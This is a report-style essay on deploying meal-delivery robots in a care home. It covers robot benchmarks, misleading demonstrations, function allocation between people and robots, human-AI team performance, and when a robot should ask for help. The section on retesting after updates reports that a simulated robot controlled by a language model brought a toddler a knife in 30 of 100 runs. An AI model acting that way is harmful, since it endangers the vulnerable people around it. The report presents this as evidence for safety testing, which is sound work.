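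General-purpose language models have also become surprisingly good at controlling robots. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, briefly led the RoboDojo ranking, ahead of models built for robots. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that in tests on a real arm, Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. By the same 95 per cent standard as before, the true success rate on the block task could still be as low as 78 per cent.

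By late November, the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in model use, far more than a care worker earns in that time.

*RoboArena* (2025) ranks robot policies using comparisons by evaluators at seven universities, who ran pairs of policies on real robots. The data set had grown to 10,783 attempts by 17 July 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). With that much data, researchers can tell which policy is better, but a manager also needs to know whether the better one is good enough.

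The BEHAVIOR results show a year's progress most clearly, though only in simulation. The 2025 winner completed 12.4 per cent of its attempts at 50 chores. The 2026 winner completed 48.2 per cent of its attempts at 100 chores, with a tighter time limit. The second-placed system, built by He and colleagues, completed about 38 per cent of its attempts at the original 50 chores in their own tests, so easier new chores don't explain the rise.

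*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that factories are trying out humanoids too. A pilot shows that a company is interested, but to decide whether to give the robot a job, a factory needs to compare its parts per hour, broken parts and interventions per shift with the same numbers for the people on the line. It should also test a simpler machine. The roboticist Joydeep Biswas told AIhub (2026) in November that humanoids are rarely the right solution today. For picking something up and moving it, he prefers a robot on wheels because its base is stable.

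### Why handling objects is harder than reasoning

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at board games and intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. To explain this paradox, he argued that evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find the older skills effortless and so underestimate how hard they are.

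Robots still struggle with some tasks that involve handling objects, but not all. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 25 November 2026) tested language models controlling a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and got every sum on an abacus and every melody on a toy piano right. It also fitted a part onto a moving cart every time. But in 90 attempts, all the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

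One reason for the gap is a shortage of data. Language models learned from the text of the internet, and nothing comparable exists for movement. The BEHAVIOR organisers supply 20,000 demonstrations, but these total only 1,950 hours, about what one full-time employee works in a year. Figure addresses the shortage by recording human behaviour. Its model succeeded in 56 per cent of trials when pretrained on these recordings, but in only 9 per cent without that pretraining, using the same task data. The robot's body was the same in both cases, so lack of experience must have caused many of the failures.

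Touch is another reason, because a camera can't measure how hard a gripper is squeezing and the fingers often hide the object. Figure's first Helix model worked from images and joint positions. Its successor also uses touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, tested language models on simulated robots. GPT-6 Astra solved 77 per cent of 391 tasks when it could read the exact state of the simulation and restart without limit. It solved 30 per cent of the same tasks with only the robot's sensors and normally no restarts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 24 per cent of a slightly larger set under these harder conditions. For steps that need precision, being able to restart helped, but knowing exactly where everything was did not help by itself. Better cameras may therefore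 not be enough for such steps, and a robot in a real kitchen cannot start again after breaking a bowl.

Speed also matters. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. Such pauses are tolerable when the robot is stacking blocks, but not when a wet plate is slipping.

The gap between robots and people is closing, and lately it has been closing fast. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported solving a series of very difficult handling tasks by training its model further on them. Four months later π0.7 matched such specially trained models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. The share of their tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months.

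Playground calculates that within a year the top system would finish about nine in ten of RoboDojo's hardest real-robot tasks if progress continued at its pace since September, but only about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. These estimates are so far apart that the manager should plan to retest soon rather than rely on either.

### What a demonstration leaves out

When the Wall Street Journal tried NEO, a home robot from 1X, in October 2025, a voice explained, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) recounts the test and examines ten videos from robot makers. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. One had partial labels, five had none, and Token Runner could not check the last. Without a label, viewers can't tell whether somebody was steering the robot.

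Remote control has legitimate uses. 1X tells customers they can book an expert to remotely guide its NEO robot through a chore it doesn't know, and recordings of these sessions can help train the robot. But a film of a remotely controlled robot mostly shows what the hardware can do under human control. A buyer who mistakes this for autonomy will not plan for the operator they will have to hire.

Even a film of a fully autonomous robot can mislead if it includes only successes. When He and colleagues recalculated their BEHAVIOR results using only the best of all their past runs for each test situation, the success rate rose from 41 to 79.5 per cent, although the robot had not improved. They call the higher figure an optimistic upper bound, but people who edit promotional films select runs in the same way and don't usually say so.

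The choice of tasks can also affect a careful comparison. Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 chores to GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 0.639 on BEHAVIOR's scale, against 0.108 for the policy they had trained. They had picked those chores because Astra did better on them in earlier trials, so the result does not show that Astra is six times as good at housework in general.

The manager should ask how many attempts the makers filmed, what happened in the ones they didn't show, and who could take control of the robot. A log of every remote session and unedited video of an evening in the home's own corridors are more useful than unplugging the internet to see whether the robot keeps working. That test isn't fair because models like GPT-6 Astra are too large to run on board, so a robot that relies on one could stop even if no person was controlling it.

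### Testing again after an update

A robot's success rate depends on its particular combination of hardware, software and instructions. BusinessGhana reports that in an early experiment with an air fryer, a Physical Intelligence robot succeeded 5 per cent of the time, then 95 per cent after researchers spent half an hour rewording the instructions. Wang and colleagues found that, with the same language model, changing the software that connects it to its tools could shift the success rate by up to 12 percentage points.

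Text-only results cannot replace a new trial. The Claude models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested nearly always behaved well when they answered written questions about everyday situations. When the same models controlled a simulated robot in those situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. An update that makes the robot better at conversation could leave it no safer at carrying a tray, or even less safe.

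The home should therefore keep a fixed set of test deliveries, add every past failure to it, and repeat it after each update and after physical changes such as a new gripper or new bowls. A test of 50 deliveries will reveal a serious decline but can miss a moderate one. If an update raised the failure rate from 1 to 6 per cent, the robot would still complete all 50 without a mistake about one time in twenty. The home would be wise to have someone walk beside the robot again for a while after an update, and to insist on a contract that lets the home postpone an update until it has time to test it.

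## Dividing the work between people and the robot

After the trials, the care home's manager knows how often the robot, the porter and the care worker each deliver a supper properly. A simple, intuitive rule would be to give each task to whoever does it best. Researchers in function allocation have been arguing for seventy-five years about whether this rule works.

### Fitts's list and its critics

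In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control, in which he and nine co-authors compared people with the machines of the day. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its eleven statements, which come to this:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
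| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

An engineer who takes the list literally automates everything in the right-hand column and leaves the rest to people. At supper, the robot would carry the trays, while the care worker would sort out the bowls and notice who isn't eating well. The first manager divided the evening's work in much the same way, so the list is a decent first guess. But some entries are badly out of date. Computers long ago became better than people at storing and recalling information. Fitts and his colleagues had warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would build.

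Nehemiah Jordan accepted in 1963 that the facts in such lists were correct, but he objected to comparing people with machines at all. The comparison requires a common measure, such as trays per hour. Once engineers can describe work that precisely, they can usually build a machine that beats the person on that measure, so the method tends to remove people from every task it covers. Jordan preferred to treat the two as complementary, because people have the flexibility that machines lack but work less consistently. Today's robots have some flexibility, since a vision-language model can plan around a missing bowl. But the robot and the care worker can still make up for each other's mistakes as long as they fail in different situations.

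Dekker and Woods (2002) argued in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that no list of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" can work, even if it is up to date. Moving a task from a person to a machine changes the work around it, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. A designer who relies on such a list assumes that everything else stays the same. When the robot carries the trays, for example, the care worker no longer walks past every open door, so she may not see the resident who has slid down in his chair. She also has new jobs, such as keeping the corridor clear and finding out why the robot has stopped.

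*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) similarly argues that automation frees up less of people's time than designers expect, because it creates new mental work, often at the wrong moment. Employers also tend to use whatever time it does save to get more done, faster, which Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems. In the care home, this would mean giving ten more residents to a worker who no longer carries trays.

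De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory of what engineers tend to automate, not as a design manual. They think it is simple, easy to understand and applicable to many kinds of system, and that it captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that machines take over the functions they perform better than people do. They also complain that theories of complementarity give designers plenty to think about but do not settle whether to automate a particular function.

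That complaint is fair, because somebody has to carry the trays tonight. But the manager needs advice, and firms usually automating whatever machines do better doesn't show that they should.

### A test with a robot arm

Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, tried out the old comparison on people working together with a robot arm. Twenty-six participants removed dark patches from a screen by holding a tool over them and pressing down, as if they were grinding damage off a fan blade. Pressing anywhere else caused new damage. Each participant tried four arrangements:

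1. They did everything by hand.
2. They positioned the tool and the robot pressed.
3. The robot positioned the tool and they pressed.
4. The robot did both, and they watched it and pushed a button when it strayed.

Fitts's list favours the second arrangement over the third, because people adapt better and machines apply force more evenly. Participants caused less new damage with the second arrangement and found it less frustrating, but they took about as long as with the third. Neither arrangement beat working by hand on speed or damage, and the robot was clearly fastest when it did both parts under supervision. The experiment therefore supports Fitts's list only for a designer who has already decided to split the task. The robot also had an easy job, because it followed a programmed path over the patches and didn't have to find them.

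Participants rated the second arrangement as more useful and satisfying than working by hand, probably because it was less tiring. Supervising was the least tiring, but it left them feeling less useful and less engaged. Mol and colleagues connect this with what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. People lost much more of their sense of autonomy when the robot controlled the tool's position than when it controlled the force. A care home might therefore have the robot push a heavy trolley while the care worker steers. Participants did only five short trials of each arrangement, so the study can't show how people would feel after a month.

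### Levels and stages of automation

Fitts's list assigns each function either to a person or to a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels between the two. Applied to choosing a bowl for the microwave, the usual version of the scale runs roughly like this:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The care worker chooses without help |
| 2–4 | The robot lists the bowls, narrows them down to a few, or suggests one |
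| 5 | The robot suggests a bowl and uses it if she approves |
| 6 | The robot uses the bowl unless she objects within a set time |
| 7 | The robot uses the bowl, then tells her |
| 8–9 | The robot tells her only if she asks, or only if it decides to |
| 10 | The robot chooses, acts and ignores her |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 is important for a robot that asks for help, because the care worker may be too busy to answer. In that case, a level 5 robot keeps waiting, while a level 6 robot heats the bowl without an answer.

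In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided each function into four stages that can be automated to different levels: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. For example, the robot could photograph every returned plate and work out by itself who has eaten much less than usual, leave the nurse to decide what to do, and then fetch the snack she orders. The second manager's record of uneaten food automates only the first stage. If nobody has the job of reading the record and acting on it, a resident could keep losing weight even though the home has the data to show it.

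Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to choose the levels of automation by first considering the effects on people, such as workload, awareness of the situation, misplaced trust and loss of skill. Designers should consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes only after that.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in 2012 that the department stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. It argued that a mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous, and that the right division of work between person and computer can differ for each function and change during the mission. The supper robot is near the top of the scale when it steers round a chair, at level 5 when it is unsure about a bowl, and at level 1 when a resident refuses a meal, so an average level would be meaningless.

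Bradshaw and colleagues welcomed the recommendation and added objections. It isn't always clear which of two behaviours belongs higher on the scale, because a machine can be highly self-sufficient without being free to direct itself. The early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them. Mistakes would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed the rovers in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

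Much of this criticism concerns how people have used the scale. The board itself noted that people often misread Sheridan's levels as steps toward full autonomy. The levels are still a quick way for the manager and the maker to check that they mean the same thing when they discuss a single decision, such as whether the robot must wait for approval before heating a bowl.

The right division also depends on who is free. Even if the robot were better than the care worker at both carrying trays and clearing tables, it couldn't do both at once. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called Chaski that chooses and schedules the robot's actions within a shared plan. It takes into account how far the person has got and how long she would be idle. With a scheduler like that, the robot could clear tables while the care worker feeds someone, and leave the tables to her when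 she has time.

### Coactive design

A manager who has chosen a level still doesn't know what the care worker needs to help the robot. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for finding out. The designer breaks the job into small tasks and grades how well each team member could perform each one: reliably, less than reliably, only with help, or not at all. The designer then grades whether support from the others could make the task possible, more reliable or more efficient, or would not help.

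The method covers "hard" dependencies, where the task fails without help, such as drying the wet plate. It also covers "soft" ones, where help only improves the result. Mentioning that a resident is eating in her room tonight is a soft dependency, because the robot would eventually find her anyway. Johnson and colleagues have the impression that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependencies.

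Finally, the designer specifies what team members must be able to observe, predict and direct. Fong's remotely driven vehicle avoided obstacles well but couldn't always determine whether it could drive through one. The driver therefore had to be able to see the obstacle, count on the vehicle to ask before going on, and change what it did next. Fong met all three requirements with a picture and a yes-or-no question on a handheld computer.

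For the care home, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Task | Who performs it | Who can support, and why | What they need to observe, predict and direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying trays | Robot, reliably | Care worker, to save time by opening doors | She sees where it is heading and can stop it |
| Choosing a bowl for the microwave | Robot, usually correctly | Care worker, to prevent mistakes | She sees both bowls, knows it will ask if in doubt, and can name the right one |
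| Lifting a wet plate | Robot, but its grip is too weak | Anyone nearby, because it can't manage alone | The helper sees which plate is wet, knows the arm will keep still, and can tell the robot to continue |
| Feeding a resident who cannot manage a spoon | Care worker, reliably | Robot, to save her a walk to the kitchen | She knows when the next tray will come and can delay it |
| Noticing that somebody has stopped eating | Care worker, usually | Robot, to catch what she misses | She sees the record of returned plates the same evening and can correct it |
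| Responding to a refused supper | Resident or nurse | Robot, to save time by reporting it | The nurse sees who refused what, knows the robot will wait, and can order something else |

The robot helps the care worker with feeding and with noticing who has stopped eating, although a literal reading of Fitts's list would leave both tasks to her alone. A full analysis would also swap the roles, so that if the care worker carried the trays, the robot could still warn her about a wet floor.

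Johnson and colleagues mark the grades with colours from green to red. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) applies similar colours to a humanoid opening a door, so that its developers can see which steps need work. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) turns the colours into scores from 0 to 3 and adds them up for each team member. The totals make team members easy to compare, but they hide the details that made the analysis useful, such as whether a robot with an excellent total can lift a wet plate.

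Johnson and colleagues tried their method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Twenty-six teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid that had to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle and attach a hose to a tap. Their team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. We can't tell from one win how much was due to the method, rather than to the operators' skill or the team's considerable work on making the robot walk reliably.

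For the hose task, the team first recorded the steps of a successful grasp and had the robot replay them automatically. This failed repeatedly because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip. The team then let the operator preview each step of a script and change, repeat or skip it. Over five runs of the task they used 50 of these scripts, half of which ran without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

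The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen and the rest by the clumsier method of moving individual joints. Three of the five runs would have failed without joint control, so a care home shouldn't give up a manual control just because staff rarely use it. The operator also paused the scripts about nine times per run and corrected them about seven times, which a trained operator with no other duties can manage but a care worker with a room full of residents can't. The 2026 thesis *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* still uses coactive design, and its interfaces are also for expert operators.

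### When a team beats its better member

Even if the manager divides the work carefully, the robot and the care worker may do worse together than one of them would alone. Suppose the robot picks the right bowl in 90 cases out of 100, and the care worker would get 85 right. If the robot passes her ten cases at random, it gets 81 of the remaining 90 right on average and she gets 8.5 of her ten. Their total of 89.5 is slightly lower than the 90 the robot would get right alone.

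Suppose the robot hands her exactly the ten cases it would get wrong. These are probably harder than average, so say she gets only seven right. Together they get 90 + 7 = 97 right, far more than either would alone.

In general, the number of extra correct answers is

n × (h − r)

where n is the number of cases the robot passes on, h is the person's accuracy on those cases and r is the accuracy the robot would have had on the same cases. For the random cases this gives 10 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.5, and for the robot's errors 10 × (0.7 − 0) = 7. Overall averages, which a comparison in Fitts's style relies on, don't appear in the formula. Somebody who is worse than the robot on the whole can help a great deal if she is better at the cases she receives.

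No robot can predict exactly which cases it will get wrong, but engineers can train algorithms to choose which ones to pass on to a person. If the robot passed on 20 of 100 cases, including eight of the ten it would get wrong, and the care worker got 16 of those 20 right, they would get 94 right in total. Asking her doesn't help with cases they would both get wrong, such as a metal bowl enamelled to look like china, which could fool her as easily as the robot.

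Experiments suggest that teams of people and AI often do no better than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone.

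When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People judging the reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's advice, which was still worse than the AI alone. The equivalent in a home would be a care worker who makes the robot's choices worse. People classifying birds went from 81 per cent alone to 90 per cent with advice, which beat both their own score and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but their analysis doesn't test it.

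In over 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as if the care worker had to approve every bowl. A robot that asks only when it is unsure is different, because the care worker doesn't get the chance to overrule it on the easy cases. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.22, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss.

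Better AI has not solved the problem. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and analysed experiments that used generative AI, and obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself.

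The new analysis also found that combinations did better when people and AI divided the labour, for instance by handling different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of this kind. The new result is promising but still needs to be tested in a controlled experiment, because the experiments may also differ in other ways and Vaccaro and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made.

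As robots improve, there will be more tasks that they do better without a person checking everything. The manager should therefore be wary of having the care worker approve every bowl, but this doesn't mean the care worker is unnecessary. The 2024 analysis leaves out jobs that neither partner can do alone. It also mostly measures average performance, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors. If the care worker keeps metal out of the microwave, for example, a few extra lukewarm suppers would be acceptable.

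Neither analysis examines robots separately, so the home needs its own figures. *Physical AI* recommends measuring the team's competence separately from the robot's, and reporting how much the partners have practised together and what happens when one of them changes. The manager should repeat the test deliveries with the robot and the care worker together, and then with an agency worker who has never met the robot. The regular care worker will have learned how the robot behaves, so without the second test the manager could easily mistake her skill for the robot's.

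## Deciding when a question is worth its cost

If the robot passes ten doubtful cases to the care worker, more of them may be handled correctly, but she has to stop what she is doing ten times. Some mistakes do so little harm that the robot should risk them rather than interrupt her. Engineers can work out which ones by comparing the expected loss from acting with the expected loss from asking.

### The threshold

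Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work out when a question is worth its cost for a robot that has just failed at a task, for instance because an object slipped out of its gripper. The robot has a repair ready for each possible cause, such as squeezing harder if its grip was too weak. It can act on its own diagnosis, or ask a person one question and then act. Costs are in units of one retry. A correct repair costs 1. A wrong repair costs 10 more, because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start again. A question costs 3, because it interrupts the person.

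If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected cost of acting is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

The helper isn't perfect. She names the true cause 80 per cent of the time, gives a useless answer such as "hard to say from here" 15 per cent of the time, and names a wrong cause 5 per cent of the time. After a useless answer the robot goes with its own diagnosis, and after a wrong one it carries out the wrong repair. The expected cost of asking is therefore

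3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The two costs are equal when p is 5 ÷ 8.5, or about 0.59. A robot that is right 40 per cent of the time should ask, because asking costs 5.4 and acting costs 7. At 80 per cent it should act, because acting costs 3 and asking costs 4.8.

The helper's answer saves the robot 8 − 8.5p on average, before subtracting the cost of asking. Decision theorists call this saving the value of information, and the robot should ask whenever it exceeds that cost. The saving is at most 8, when the robot is always wrong on its own (p = 0), so the robot should never ask this helper if asking costs 10.

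| Price of a question | Ask if the robot's diagnosis is right less often than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | Never ask |

This reasoning predates robots that ask for help. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied it in 1999 to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Because LookOut could also do nothing, it had two thresholds instead of one. It did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and opened the calendar above the higher one. A supper robot needs both thresholds when nobody has given it an order, for example when it sees a half-full plate and can't tell whether the resident has finished.

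### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A cost of 10 for a wrong repair makes sense only if the robot can put things right afterwards, which it can't if it has scalded a resident. Raising the extra cost of a mistake from 10 to 100 in the same equations moves the threshold from 0.59 to 0.91, so the robot asks much more often. Raising it to 1,000 moves the threshold only to 0.94, and the threshold goes no higher however bad the mistake is.

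The limit comes from the helper, because the helper names a wrong cause one time in twenty and the robot always obeys. A robot that is right 95 per cent of the time would make a mistake in 5 per cent of cases if it acted without asking, and in nearly 6 per cent if it asked. If the mistake would injure somebody, both figures are far too high, and the robot needs a better option, such as checking with a second person or putting the soup down.

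Irreversible mistakes also change how a robot can learn. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try every action and make up for the bad results later, but Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. If one of two untried actions leads to permanently good results and the other to permanently bad ones, a learner has no safe way to tell which is which without outside information.

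Plaut and colleagues give the learner a mentor who, when asked, shows what she would do. The learner asks when its situation is unlike any it has met, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar situations. They proved that the learner's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks can both fall towards zero over time. The proof requires that similar situations call for similar actions, which may not hold if a metal bowl looks like a china one.

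Progress may also be very slow. The proven upper limit on the total shortfall after T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, and ignoring constants, a million steps would only about halve the limit on the average shortfall. Real learners may do much better than this, but a care home should not expect the questions to stop in the first month.

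### Checking another sensor first

The robot may already have the information it would ask for. To find out how often this happens, Pathak and Krishna simulated thousands of failures in which a robot arm tried to pick up and move objects. They caused each failure, so they knew why it happened. In grasp failures, the grip was too weak, the object too heavy or its surface too slippery. In detection failures, the robot couldn't find the object because it was hidden, absent, dimly lit or known to the robot by another name.

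They then trained small programs to identify the cause of a failure from each sensor's data. For grasp failures, a program using the forces at the wrist and gripper was right 99 per cent of the time. The best program using camera images was right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for always guessing the most common cause. Images were enough for detection failures, where a program using them was right 91 per cent of the time.

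The researchers acknowledge that part of this contrast comes from how they built the simulation. Its images never show the effects of weight or friction, whereas a real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy pot. They also threw out the image program's result for a third kind of failure, in which the robot couldn't place an object in its container. The program scored 99.8 per cent, but only about 60 per cent from camera angles it had not seen in training, because it had learned where the container usually stood in the picture.

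Reading a sensor can be a third choice beside acting and asking. Pathak and Krishna price it at 0.5. If the robot is right with probability s after reading the sensor, the expected cost is

0.5 + 11 − 10s = 11.5 − 10s

With the 99 per cent program, that comes to about 1.6. If the robot relied on the camera and was right about 31 per cent of the time, its expected cost would be 7.9 for acting and 5.5 for asking. Even if asking had no cost, the expected cost would be 2.5, because the helper is less reliable than the force data. A robot whose plate keeps slipping should therefore check the force data from its wrist before it calls the care worker. This doesn't apply to asking which bowl she meant, because no sensor on the robot measures that.

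### What six models did

Pathak and Krishna also tested whether vision-language models make these choices sensibly. They used six publicly downloadable models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Each model saw eight pictures from a failed attempt and chose a cause from a list that included "cannot be determined".

No model working from pictures alone did better than always naming the most common cause of a grasp failure, which would have been right 40 per cent of the time. Three models answered "cannot be determined" in nearly every case, but these refusals often depended on the order of the options. When Pathak and Krishna moved "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning, refusal rates fell from 78–100 per cent to 0–6 per cent in three of the six combinations of model and failure type they tested. After the move, one model, Qwen2.5-VL,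 chose whichever option came second in 33 of 35 cases. Only two Cosmos models kept refusing in every rearrangement, and only on grasp failures.

The models' stated confidence was no better. Qwen2.5-VL gave 50 out of 100 for every grasp failure, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when it answered that nobody could tell. Four of the six models improved when given the force data as ten lines of text, but they still got only 46 to 54 per cent right, far below the small program's score from the same sensors. Once questions cost 6 or more, reading this text became the best choice for four of the models. Cosmos-Reason2 couldn't use the text at all, so a builder needs to check that the robot's model can read a sensor before relying on it.

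When the models could ask for help, they did not adjust their help rate, the share of cases in which they asked, to the cost of a question. Given how often they were right about grasp failures, they should have asked when a question cost 1 or 3 and acted when it cost 6 or 10. Three of them asked every time at every cost. Llama 3.2 asked in 19 to 29 per cent of cases, too rarely at the two lower costs. Telling the models to ask whenever their chance of being right was below the threshold did not fix this. Cosmos-Reason2, always fully confident, then asked about only 11 per cent of grasp failures at a cost of 3, when it should have asked about all of them.

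A single answer still helped a great deal. Four models were right 70 to 81 per cent of the time when they asked, about as often as the helper was. However, the helper was a script that named the cause in nearly the same words as the list. When the script instead hinted at the cause as a person might, with "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 79 to 54 per cent. When it had to answer without help, it was right about 24 per cent of the time across both kinds of failure. With these penalties, each ten-point gain in accuracy is worth 1 unit, so a question that raised accuracy from 24 to 54 per cent would barely make up for the 3-unit penalty for asking. Two other models lost only a few points when given hints, so the value of a question depends on whether the robot understands ordinary answers.

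The tests covered only 35 or 36 failures of each kind, all simulated. Much larger models now control robots, and they may diagnose failures better and respond to prices, but a buyer should test whether they do. The same arithmetic applies to any model, using its measured accuracy.

Pathak and Krishna recommend that builders stage failures of each type before the robot starts work, measure how often its diagnosis is right, and compare that rate with the threshold to decide whether it should act, check a sensor or ask. This is sound advice, and ordinary software can apply it without relying on the model's own estimate of its confidence. They staged 25 failures of each type, which can leave a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way, so a robot close to the threshold needs more trials. Using one figure per type also makes the robot treat obvious and difficult cases alike. A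 reliable measure of its confidence in each case would let it save its questions for the difficult ones.

### Asking when the goal is uncertain

*BALI* is a system for a different kind of doubt, in which the robot doesn't know what the person wants. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had it help simulated people cook. A person says something like "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starts boiling water. BALI uses a language model to list dishes that fit, and gives each a probability. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities,

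H = −Σ p log p

which is zero when one dish is certain and highest when all are equally likely. It asks when

H > C(t) × log n

where n is the number of dishes on the list and C(t) is the cost of interrupting. That cost is highest just after a question, then falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot doesn't ask several questions in a row.

Dividing both sides by log n puts the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. Two equally likely dishes score 1, as do eight, so a longer list of equally likely dishes gives the robot no more reason to ask. If one of two dishes has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.47. The robot would then ask if the current cost of interrupting were 0.4 but not if it were 0.6.

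The formula doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. A robot 90 per cent sure that someone wants red sauce rather than white gets the same score as one 90 per cent sure that a bowl is plastic rather than metal. With the expected costs above, a robot this sure should go ahead if a mistake costs 10 but ask if it costs 100. BALI also considers how informative an answer would be only when choosing a question, after it has decided to ask one. It could therefore interrupt someone who has no useful answer to give.

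These gaps matter little for cooking, and the questions helped. In 967 simulated sessions, BALI's top guess at the dish was right 57.5 per cent of the time without questions and at least 75 per cent of the time with them. It asked about 1.9 questions per session. The robot's unnecessary steps fell from an average of 4.9 to 4.1 with a small language model, and to 3.1 with a larger one. If avoiding those 0.8 steps were the only benefit of the smaller model's questions, they would be worth asking only if an unnecessary step were at least about two and a half times as much trouble as a question. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a real robot arm and members of their research group, too few to show how people would feel about the interruptions.

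BALI needs much less information than the full calculation, because nobody has to list every possible mistake and estimate how bad each would be. A care home could use a rule like BALI's when a robot is choosing between puddings, and the full calculation for anything hot, sharp or medical.

### The price of an interruption

The figure of 3 for a question is an assumption, and the real burden on people is difficult to measure. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) had 30 students memorise ten words and walk to a workstation while a robot sometimes asked where they were going. The students remembered about 75 per cent of the words whether or not it asked, so a memory test alone would have shown no burden from the questions. But they rated the robot as less helpful when it asked, usually by less than one point out of five.

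Interrupting a nurse can do more harm than interrupting a student working with a word list. *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010) reports observations of 98 nurses at two hospitals in Sydney. Each interruption was associated with a 12.7 per cent increase in clinical errors, and the estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3 per cent with no interruptions to 4.7 per cent with four. Difficult patients could have caused both the interruptions and the errors, but an experiment in a simulated chemotherapy clinic, *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, also found that significantly more nurses made errors when interrupted.

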